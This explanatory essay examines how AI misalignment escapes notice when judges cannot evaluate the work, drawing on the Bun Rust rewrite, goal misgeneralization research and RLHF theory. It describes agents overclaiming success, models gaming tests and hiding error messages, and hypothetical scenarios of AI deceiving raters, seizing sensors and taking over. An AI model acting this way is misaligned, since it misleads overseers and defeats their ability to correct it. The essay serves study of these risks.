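# AI misalignment that goes unnoticed because people cannot judge the work

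## How a flaw can go unseen when nothing is hiding it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Developers look for misalignment mostly by checking what a system does. People rate its answers, automated tests run its code, and evaluators put it in staged situations and read the results. These checks work only if the judge, human or automatic, can tell good work from work that only looks good, and on hard tasks judges often can't. The evaluation gap is the difference between how good a piece of work is and how good its judges can tell it is. Because of this gap, a system with an unintended goal can pass every check without hiding anything. Ordinary mistakes pass for the same reason, and they are much easier to document.

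In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once for 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. Two more copies reviewed each line, with instructions to find faults. The complete test suite, which makes over 1.3 million checks on Linux alone, then passed on all six platforms. Sumner, who works at Bun's owner, Anthropic, accepted the code.

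By Sumner's count, the rewrite still broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. One involved a list in which Bun stores long filenames. The old code had calculated how much room the list needed, but the agents put in the number 64 as a stand-in. That cut the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and Bun crashed because some real projects had more. Anyone who read that line of code could have seen a comment describing the number as a stand-in until a later phase of the work.

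Few people could have reached the flaw by reading the code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006, put the fastest sensible reading speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 2,000 to 2,500 hours to read a million lines, which is a year or more of full-time work. The figure is old and comes from a company that sold reviewing software. But even if a reviewer could read ten times faster, they would still need about 25 eight-hour days to read what the agents wrote in 11 days.

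By most measures the port went well. It fixed 128 older bugs, and Anthropic's own coding product switched to it in June. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI coding tools, Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. Sumner meant that as good news, but one would expect the same report if the port had a flaw that no user was yet large enough to run into.

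### Training on ratings and tests

The stand-in number was a mistake that can be explained without supposing a wrong goal. To see how a wrong goal could go unnoticed in the same way, it helps to know how developers give a model anything like a goal.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to produce outputs that people want, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how RLHF would work for a coding system. The system writes two versions of a change to a program, and a programmer picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which version a programmer would prefer. They then have the coding system produce new work, score it with the reward model, and adjust the system so that high-scoring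 work becomes more likely. If a computer can check the work, the score can come from tests instead, with reward only for code that passes.

The programmer wants a feature that works now, next year, and on other people's machines. The rating and the passed test are proxies, measurable stand-ins for that goal. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) gives the example of a reward model that has learned from raters' choices that longer answers tend to be better. A model in training can then raise its score by padding its answers.

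### The coin at the end of the level

Better proxies would reduce reward hacking, but they would not determine which goal a system learns. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0, so the reward was exactly right. But during training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

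A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), measured this. Its standard agent picked up the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, but an agent indifferent to coins would have run into it by accident in 55.5%. The small difference may come only from skill at staying alive. In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, and the system stays competent. Their formal definition compares two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the agent takes in the new environment. The first, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, is the probability of the path if it came from something pursuing a reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The second, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, is the probability of the path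 if it came from a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. The second condition excludes agents that are merely incompetent, such as one that blunders into a wall.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learning system. Training selects one model from a large family of possible models because it scores well on the training data. Two models can score equally well on that data but behave differently elsewhere, and which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and partly on chance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model's behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended task, even though a little extra tuning would be enough for the model to do that task. "Goal" here describes behaviour,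 so the model need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

Competence makes this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans using a biased idea of what is valuable. If the agent gets better at predicting the world, it will plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

### Visible, concealed and unseen

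Anyone watching the game can see the character run past the coin. Some failures of language models are just as easy to see, so the people judging the output can correct them. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten example dialogues in which the model's part was to request two unknown values from the user before working out a sum. When the problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher's output was "What's 6?"

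In deliberate concealment, a system knows that people would disapprove of its aims or errors and acts to hide them. Young's example is an imaginary gardening system, Beta, whose real aim is to save itself computing effort. Plain grass serves that aim best, but Beta has learned that the owner would not allow it, so it plants native flowers for the owner's visits and goes back to grass afterwards. If $A$ is the system's goal, $B$ its behaviour and $O$ whether anyone is watching, then $I(B;O|A)$ is close to zero in an honest system, because once the goal is known, knowing whether anyone is watching barely helps to predict the behaviour. In Beta it is high, which is why Young recommends unpredictable inspections.

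The flaw in Bun went unseen because of the evaluation gap. The reviewers either lacked the time to reach the line with the 64 or did not see what that number would do to a large project. Nothing suggests that the agents worked differently when Sumner was reading, and an unannounced inspection would have found the same million lines, including the 64 and the frank comment beside it.

A system that has nothing to hide can later start deceiving people without any change in its goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that has learned to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code. While useful code is the surest way to earn clicks, the system does exactly the work its makers wanted and has nothing to conceal. A more capable version later finds that it can earn more clicks by breaking into other computers, and does so only when confident that its overseers will not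 notice. Shah and colleagues treat such a deceptive system as one possible outcome of goal misgeneralization, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes plain misgeneralization from learned optimizers with objectives of their own, which "may conceal" themselves by design.

In some real cases, it is hard to tell whether anything is hiding the flaw. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that skip the trickier parts of a large task and then hand in a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with checkmarks. When asked whether they completed the full instructions, they typically say right away that they did not. Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, a learned habit of making work look successful, and doubts that any coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage causes it. These are one researcher's impressions,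 mostly of two Claude models on unusually hard tasks.

### Where the gap comes from

In the Bun case, judges ran out of time, but judges can also lack expertise. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It ran to 100,000 lines and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites. Carlini was open about its limits and warned that the automatic checker must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Lattner, a longtime compiler engineer, then reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Several choices looked to Lattner like ways of passing tests where a human engineer would have built something general. Lattner expected the program to do poorly outside its test suite,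 and the bug reports seemed to confirm this. The 99% score did not show the problem, and most people who use compilers could not have found it in the design.

In other cases the judge is competent but judges too early. Shah and colleagues built a small simulated world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster the more of them are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping helped. Its reward climbed to a peak, and soon afterwards most of the simulated worlds had no trees. The agent then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop more sparingly. Someone grading it at the peak would have given it its highest marks so far. When the researchers turned off regrowth from bare ground, the agent still felled the last tree, and no recovery was possible.

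The hardest gap to close is a question nobody thought to ask. Another hypothetical case in Shah and colleagues' paper is an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met friends in restaurants, so "book restaurants" and "book whatever she prefers" produced identical bookings, and no tester had a reason to try a case where they differ. Many things never vary in training data; the paper mentions cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war. Similarly, Bun's test suite passed in full, so it cannot have contained a test that exceeded the new filename limit. Greenblatt reports something similar of AI reviewers, which are much more likely to miss cheating unless someone tells them to look for it and what kind to look for.

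### A wrong signal or a wrongly learned goal

A trained system may do the wrong thing because of the training signal or because of what it learned from that signal. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective used to score the system, and the revealed objective that best describes its behavior. Padded answers come from a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, because the reward model rewarded length. In CoinRun, the reward was correctly given for the coin, so the mismatch is between the design and revealed objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both mismatches.

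Goal misgeneralization is difficult to tell from a wrong training signal, even when the failure is obvious. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. If its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the subject, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the training signal was wrong. Shah and colleagues left the case open. They had asked an InstructGPT researcher, who guessed that the raters had been split.

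When people can recognise a bad answer, they can look for its cause by going back through the training record to see whether raters rewarded that behaviour. But judges who approved faulty code because they could not see the fault will not see it on a second reading either. Their record shows good marks for work that looks good, so they cannot tell from it whether the marks were wrong or the system learned the wrong lesson from correct ones. The two problems need different remedies. More varied training helped in CoinRun, where the reward was right, but if the ratings are wrong, more ratings from the same judges will reinforce the error.

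None of this establishes how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples reveal little about frequency. Researchers first need to measure how often people approve wrong work when they have a fair chance to check it, and whether training on their approval raises that rate, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes in his scenarios. They also need to learn whether ratings given after the consequences are known catch what earlier ratings missed, whether a model can report a flaw in its own goal, and how far AI assistance can make up for what human judges lack. They then need to compare the laboratory results with the software and research that AI agents now produce. Developers who release models one at a time and fix what goes wrong are relying on faults becoming noticeable, and on each model's unseen faults being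 only a little worse than the last one's.

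## Arguments that training leaves behind the flaws judges miss

The best-known argument that training on human judgement ends badly comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which predates most of the systems that could test it. Christiano offered it as an alternative to the scenario in which a malicious AI suddenly seizes power. The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence while looking harmless, but the argument in the first part requires only that people reward what they can measure. Christiano, Cotra and others have since added claims about the mistakes judges make, how training exploits those mistakes and why people may not correct them in time. Critics dispute nearly all of this, and experiments can settle some of the disputes.

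### Trial and error needs a score

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, because no attempt can be scored. The helper has to understand why the advice would lead to a good outcome.

Christiano gives other examples of a measurable goal paired with one that is harder to measure. Police can reduce reported crime or actual crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper or the client's real control over resources. Institutions already favour the goal they can measure. Machine learning widens the gap between progress on the two goals, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for one that scores well, but it can't do this for a goal without a score.

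At first, a proxy such as profit rises along with the goal it stands for, since companies earn profits by making things people want. Christiano expects that with enough optimisation, profit would come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to change the world would end up with advisers who convince them that they have. Trial and error could produce such advisers without any plan to deceive, because it keeps whatever advice satisfies the investor. People would notice some of these problems and improve the proxies, until the system became too complicated for them to fix by reasoning about it. There might never be a clear moment of failure. Most people would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well.

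One objection is that people apply every new method too widely, see where it fails and pull back, usually without much harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. With vinegar excluded, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts Dantzig went back to common sense.

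But anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a bad diet, and Dantzig was free to reject it. A closer parallel would be a diet that tasted fine but damaged the kidneys over twenty years. Some defenders of Christiano's scenario also limit it to a world where AI handles most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no historical precedent. This limit answers the historical objection but makes the scenario much harder to test in advance.

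Critics have also asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of machine learning. In 2019 machine learning also needed massive datasets and was poor at learning causes, and someone could have written a disaster story about either limit. The usual reply is that progress will remove those other limits. A more capable model may learn from less data, but a judge who can't tell good advice from bad will still rate its advice wrongly. This seems right as long as the judging stays the same. Researchers can measure whether training on approval then raises approval faster than it raises quality.

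### What consistent mistakes teach a model

Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out over many ratings, but consistent biases remain, and a model can raise its score by matching them. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagined a company, Magma, that uses human feedback and other scores to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks. Cotra assumed that Magma develops AI as fast as it can, that the method keeps working until Alex can do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures.

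People predictably undervalue some harms. They like quick fixes with delayed harms, such as diet pills and subprime loans. They spend too little on preventing rare disasters such as pandemics, and are slow to act on harms that affect many people a little, such as air pollution. In one of Cotra's examples, the model makes Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to cope with a rare shortage. Its raters would regularly see the efficiency but might never encounter a shortage.

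In Cotra's story, Alex understands its raters' psychology and exploits it, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". The concealment is deliberate, and the story ends with Alex and its copies trying to take over. However, a model could learn to favor lean supply chains without knowing that its raters neglect shortages. If those supply chains get better ratings, training strengthens whatever in the model produces them. Such a model would be less dangerous in one respect, because it couldn't work out what new raters were likely to miss.

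Cotra expects the obvious remedies to prevent most everyday failures, such as prejudiced speech and accidental deletions of code. Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, make Alex justify its choices, stage situations that tempt it to misbehave, and penalise bad behaviour that comes to light later. But the mistakes that even the better raters make would remain. Let $R_h$ be the reward for straightforwardly honest work, and $R_g$ the reward for work that is honest except where a rater's mistake makes something else earn more reward. Then $R_g \ge R_h$, and the two are equal only if training never gives the model such a mistake to exploit.

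Training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest reward. Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy, so training would settle on it even if another strategy scored slightly higher. Cotra was not persuaded, and thought it risky to rely on a training method powerful enough to produce an AI scientist but too weak to find a strategy with higher reward. If a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun, in principle it could also learn a better goal than a faulty reward specifies. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to train models on the ratings of fallible judges and compare the results with ground truth.

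### Approval without deception

Even if developers could prevent AI systems from deceiving anyone, judges might still approve bad plans. True statements in a well-chosen order can be very persuasive. Developers who generate many plans and keep the ones people like are selecting for persuasiveness, even if no model is trying to persuade. Judges may not ask about an effect they would care about, as when King Midas approved of turning everything he touched into gold. They may also feel pressure to use respectable measures that leave out something important, or become attached to a plan and make excuses for its problems.

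Arguably, a plan can be bad even if the people concerned honestly approved it, because their approval at the time is only part of the evidence about what they want. How they behave, what they enjoy, and what they say after reflection or years later are also evidence. Selecting plans for immediate approval can produce plans that win approval but conflict with all this other evidence. On this view, a flaw too subtle for anyone ever to object to would not be a flaw, so the argument depends on people approving things that they would later recognise as mistakes. Researchers can test that by asking the same people again once the consequences are clear. If the two verdicts differ, however, an experiment can't always establish which one to trust, because living with a decision can also change what people value.

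Another objection is that the owners of an honest AI could ask it which requests they would later regret. But honesty requires more than not telling lies. Any true statement can move some of a listener's beliefs towards the truth and others away from it, so no system can avoid misleading people altogether. At most, it can avoid misleading them about things that matter to them, which requires a good understanding of what those things are. This may still be possible, since language models already learn a lot about human preferences from text.

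### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for trusting judges in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If judging work is easier than producing it, people can supervise systems about as capable as themselves, and with AI help they can supervise more capable ones. Leike didn't need this to hold forever, because the plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research, check its work carefully, and use it to solve the harder problem of aligning systems much smarter than people.

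Puzzles are the clearest examples of work that is easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished one is trivial. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Leike points to sports fans who can tell which team is winning and to buyers who can compare phones they could never build. But buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market.

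Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet in an experiment, reviewing committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time ($0.25^2 + 0.75^2$). Committees with the same blind spot would also agree about the same flawed paper. Leike accepts that the result is about getting papers into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether those papers advance science.

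The standard counterexample in computer science is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Defenders of judging reply that this rarely matters in practice, because someone who asks for a program that stops and receives one they can't follow can ask for a clearer one. Leike gives a similar answer about models with reliable hunches that they can't justify. People would have to discard the work, perhaps with a substantial loss of efficiency. Leike thought that researchers could tolerate this loss, since an AI that only does alignment research doesn't compete in a market. A company selling software does, so it has more reason to accept work it can't follow.

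Much of the dispute is about the difference between finding a fault and recognising one. Code is correct only if it behaves well on every input, so a single bad input shows that it is incorrect. Finding that input may take months, but someone who is given it can often confirm the fault in minutes. Defenders therefore hope that AI reviewers will find the faults and people will only have to recognise them. They have challenged sceptics to produce a security hole that an expert couldn't confirm even after learning exactly where it was. Sceptics answer that people probably wouldn't notice such a hole, so the lack of examples proves little. They add that when an AI reviewer stops finding faults, its users still don't know whether any remain.

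Bun's filename limit supports both sides. Any programmer who saw the number 64 and the comment beside it could have understood the problem, but two AI reviewers told to find faults did not get it fixed. Wei's other example, a website like Instagram, has a similar weakness. A team may need years to write the code, and Wei points out that anyone can quickly check whether the site works, but clicking through the pages will not reveal a security hole.

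The alignment researcher John Wentworth sees the ease of checking as his main disagreement with Christiano, who is optimistic about checking even though his scenario describes what happens when it fails. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that anyone who believes checking is generally easy should also believe that delegation generally works. If Wentworth believed checking was generally easy, his own views on AI would look mostly like Christiano's. The contrary view is that delegation delivers the properties a customer can check, which don't include everything the customer needs. Ergonomics is a typical example, because a badly designed chair can feel fine in the shop.

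Leike also allowed for exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. A planted flaw may be much harder to find than an accidental one, and if code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it. The last two worries can also apply to a system that doesn't hide its flaws on purpose, because training on approval can have much the same effect as an adversary. It penalises the flaws that judges catch and leaves the others alone, so the remaining flaws are increasingly ones those judges are bad at seeing.

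By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. *Alignment is not solved* reports results from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges what happened. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better than the Claude models of six months earlier. Some fairly simple training data and prompts had reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost zero. Leike's one large reservation was that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. People also need time to read the output, and four months later they no longer had it for Bun.

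The same essay reports little progress on what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, where no clear test separates good work from bad, although his team worked on them for much of 2025. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern of progress where researchers have a score and little where they don't. Leike's best guess was instead that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers didn't benefit from extra reasoning. Even an audit score near zero leaves out any misbehaviour that the judging model fails to recognise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, though its title, like Leike's, warns that alignment is unsolved.

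Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes having AI first do a huge amount of the alignment research that can be checked by experiment or formal proof, to help with the conceptual work that is harder to judge. A reader of Leike's essay doubted that anyone can separate the two kinds of work so neatly. A model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, including what to plot and which patterns to mention. If closely related models do all the research, they may also share mistakes that checking one model's work with another won't reveal. Researchers therefore have to measure how much easier judging is than producing for each kind of work, with the help and time that judges would really have.

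### When corrections stop keeping up

The remaining claim is that people won't correct the mistakes in time. Christiano explored this claim in a longer story in 2021, in which society is unusually good at correcting mistakes. AI takes over factories, finance and much of defence, and people come to judge it only by results. Sometimes those results are misleading. A financial adviser puts clients' money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make the messages coming out of the city look fine.

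People fix each of these problems by penalising advice that later turns out to be fraudulent, training on corrected accounts, and adding satellites and cameras. The models learn that a good result today is only a sign of what counts, which includes having nothing look suspicious next year. For a long time this works. People live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

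Meanwhile, the world becomes too complicated for people to follow. Christiano gives some of the reasons in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. AI systems will have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, and they will be fast and very numerous. AI may also take over the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it. In the 2021 story, machines eventually build the sensors and run the audits. Sceptical auditors always report a problem that they can't explain, the others never report one, and people can't tell which warnings are real. Finally, the machines seize the sensors, and the reports stay perfect even though people are dead or powerless. That last step is deliberate concealment, but the machines are still pursuing what their training rewarded, which is that nobody ever reports trouble.

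Christiano didn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He expected people to have more time and make much more progress than they do in the story, including with AI's help. When a reader asked why no security AI would expose the plot for a reward, he agreed that one would if it could make people understand. The story works only if the plan doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It therefore depends on the same dispute about whether people can judge the work, and evidence that they can recognise faults when AI helps them would count against it.

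People might also see the problem and still fail to stop it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists reasons why a bad situation could become permanent. Anyone who gives up AI loses out to competitors, and those who profit from it lobby against rules. People may honestly disagree about whether AI systems do more harm than good, or may come to depend on them. Eventually the systems may resist correction. Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Māori chiefs needed guns to compete with one another, and trade with the British made people better off at first, but manipulation and confiscation followed.

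Clarke's modern example is less convincing. American police departments use prediction software that is biased against people of colour, and Clarke says they keep it because it helps them meet crime targets on a limited budget. Rohin Shah, first author on the goal misgeneralization paper, asked whether people would really prefer more crime and higher costs but only human bias. Clarke agreed that they might not. So two people who take the scenario seriously were unsure whether a real system was an instance of it.

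Part of the disagreement is about values. Christiano expects AI to make people richer in absolute terms but worries about their share of influence over the future. Some readers picture a world where everyone alive has a good life but little say in what comes next, and evidence can't settle how bad that would be. Researchers also can't reproduce a machine-run economy in a laboratory. But they can test an early step in the 2021 story by checking whether feedback that arrives after the consequences teaches a model to avoid harm or only to avoid reports of it.

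## Mathematical models of a judge who sees only part of the result

Training reduces a bad habit more slowly when judges notice it less often. Suppose a model has two bad habits, each of which affects 10% of its outputs. Judges notice the first habit 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Training penalises what they notice, and we assume that each round multiplies a habit's frequency by $1 - 0.1d$, where $d$ is the chance that judges notice it. The first habit's frequency then falls by 9% of its current value each round, and the second's by 0.5%.

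| Rounds of training | First habit, per 100 outputs | Second habit, per 100 outputs | All flaws | Flaws that judges notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 0.47 |

After 50 rounds, the flaws that judges notice have fallen about 20-fold, but the real flaws have fallen only about 2.5-fold. The share of all flaws that judges catch has dropped from nearly half to about 6%. This can happen without the model having a goal or any information about the judges, and the model gets slightly better every round. But a developer who saw only the last column and assumed that real flaws had fallen by the same factor would expect one flaw per 100 outputs, when there are almost eight. More of the same training would help very slowly, because the second habit needs about 940 rounds to become as rare as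 the first is after 50.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to steer policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The calculation is a mild case because quality still improves, even though the count of noticed flaws becomes a poor guide to it. In more serious cases, improving the measure makes quality worse.

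The second habit can spread if it has even a small advantage. Suppose it also makes work look slightly better, as leaving out an awkward caveat might, and this alone would make the habit 1% more common each round. The penalty takes away only 0.5%, so the habit grows from 10% of outputs to nearly 13% after 50 rounds. The first habit would need an advantage of 9% a round just to hold steady. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses a more general way for this to happen, in which the proxy leaves out some of the things people value. If those things compete for resources with the things in the proxy, a system that keeps increasing the proxy will keep taking resources away from the things left out.

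The calculation also treats the two habits as independent. In a real network, a penalty for one behaviour changes parameters that affect others. If both habits come from the same carelessness, penalising the visible one will also reduce the other. If a fifth of the pressure on the first habit carries over to the second, the second falls to about 3% after 50 rounds instead of 7.8%. But a model could replace a visible flaw with one that judges miss.

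Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that when developers penalise the cheating an automatic monitor detects, the model may replace it with cheating the monitor can't detect. They instead let the model learn from detected cheating without penalty, but confine what it learns to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This relies on detected and undetected cheating having something in common. In their experiments, the method could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, which is encouraging, though the models were small and the monitors simple.

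The calculation keeps the chance of being noticed constant, but in practice it may rise as judges gain experience or fall as models become more capable.

### A judge who has to guess

In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched from one angle, so they couldn't tell whether the hand had grasped the ball or only moved between it and the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system when its judge sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

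Let $s$ be a full history of what the system did and what resulted, and $G(s)$ its true value to the judge. The judge sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and different histories can produce the same log. From the log the judge forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability that the real history was $s'$. The judge then values the work at the average over all the possibilities:

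$$G_{\rm obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The judge sees the logs of two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ and prefers the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(G_{\rm obs}(s_1)-G_{\rm obs}(s_2))})$. The judge therefore usually picks whichever history looks better, and does so more consistently when the difference is large or $\beta$ is higher.

If the judge saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal $G$ up to an added constant, and the constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the judge does see everything. When the judge sees only part of the result, RLHF recovers $G_{\rm obs}$ instead, however many comparisons the judge makes, and the system learns the behaviour that looks best. The same applies to direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that has no separate reward model.

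Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of two things must then go wrong. Let $J$ be the average true value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\rm obs}$ the average value it appears to have. The difference between them is the average amount by which the judge overestimates the work, $\bar E^+$, minus the average amount by which the judge underestimates it, $\bar E^-$:

$$J_{\rm obs} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

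Switching from the behaviour that is really best to the behaviour that looks best raises $J_{\rm obs}$ and lowers $J$, provided that neither is best by both measures. The left side of the equation therefore grows, and the right side can grow only if the judge overestimates more, underestimates less, or both. The proof requires that a given history always produces the same observation.

In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the system's behaviour more than it would overestimate the best behaviour, so the system looks better. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the system's behaviour less than it would underestimate the best behaviour, but the true value is lower because the system gives up something useful to show its work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work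 in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Explaining the work in detail for the full hour would inform the adviser better but leave no time for planning.

### An empty log

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install NumPy, a numerical computing package. It can skip the installation, attempt it with a short log that records only errors, or attempt it with a long log that the judge would rather not see. Attempts succeed half the time. The errors that Lang and colleagues report fit a scale on which skipping is worth 0 and a success with the short log is worth 5. The best choice is to attempt the installation with the short log.

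A success then leaves no message about NumPy, but neither does skipping the installation. If the judge is 90% confident that an empty log means success, the judge values an empty log at $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Attempting the installation produces an empty log half the time and an error message the other half, while skipping it always produces an empty log. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to do nothing, which is worth 0 but which the judge values at 4.5. This meets the formal definitions of both failures, since the judge also no longer undervalues real successes by half a point.

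A judge who is only 10% confident that an empty log means success values that log at 0.5. The assistant then learns to use the long log, which is overjustification. Neither this judge, who is too suspicious, nor the earlier one, who is too trusting, teaches the assistant to do the sensible thing.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive because they define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An assistant can meet this definition without wanting the judge to be wrong, or even knowing that there is a judge. In the NumPy case, the empty log accurately records that the assistant did nothing. A system that deliberately concealed its errors could also meet the definition, so the theorem applies to both kinds of system without distinguishing between them.

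Another example looks much more like a cover-up. The assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and it can add a command that discards error messages. On the scale that fits the reported errors, a hidden failure is 6 points worse than not trying. A judge who sees an empty log and thinks the assistant is equally likely to have failed or never tried will rate the result only 3 points worse than not trying. In this case the assistant learns to discard the messages. Trial and error can produce this habit, just as it produces skipping NumPy, because it only requires that runs without error messages get better ratings.

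The judge's suspicion can also lead the assistant to choose badly here. When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the best choice is not to attempt it. But if the judge is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure, not attempting it looks 5.4 points worse than it is. The assistant then learns to attempt the installation where the judge can see it. In further examples, the system learns to hide bad luck and to accept a loss to reveal good luck, although it controls neither.

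When Lang and colleagues simulated these situations, the assistant switched from one behaviour to another where the mathematics predicted. The match was exact for CUDA and had four exceptions for NumPy. The simulation is a useful check on the derivation, but its judge was a formula, so the match isn't evidence about how real people read logs.

The failures depend on the judge not updating their beliefs to match how the system behaves. If the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved, $J_{\rm obs}$ would equal $J$. For example, a judge who knew that the assistant always skipped NumPy would value an empty log at 0. Real raters might come to distrust empty logs, but only if they sometimes found out what had happened.

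The model can also describe judges who could see everything but lack the time to look. Someone who reads a small part of Bun's million new lines has, in effect, a partial observation. The model can also cover harm that comes later if the future is treated as the unseen part of the history, and Liang and colleagues have built a model for that case. It fits less well when a reviewer reads the crucial line but doesn't understand it, because Lang and colleagues assume that a judge who knew which history had occurred would value it correctly.

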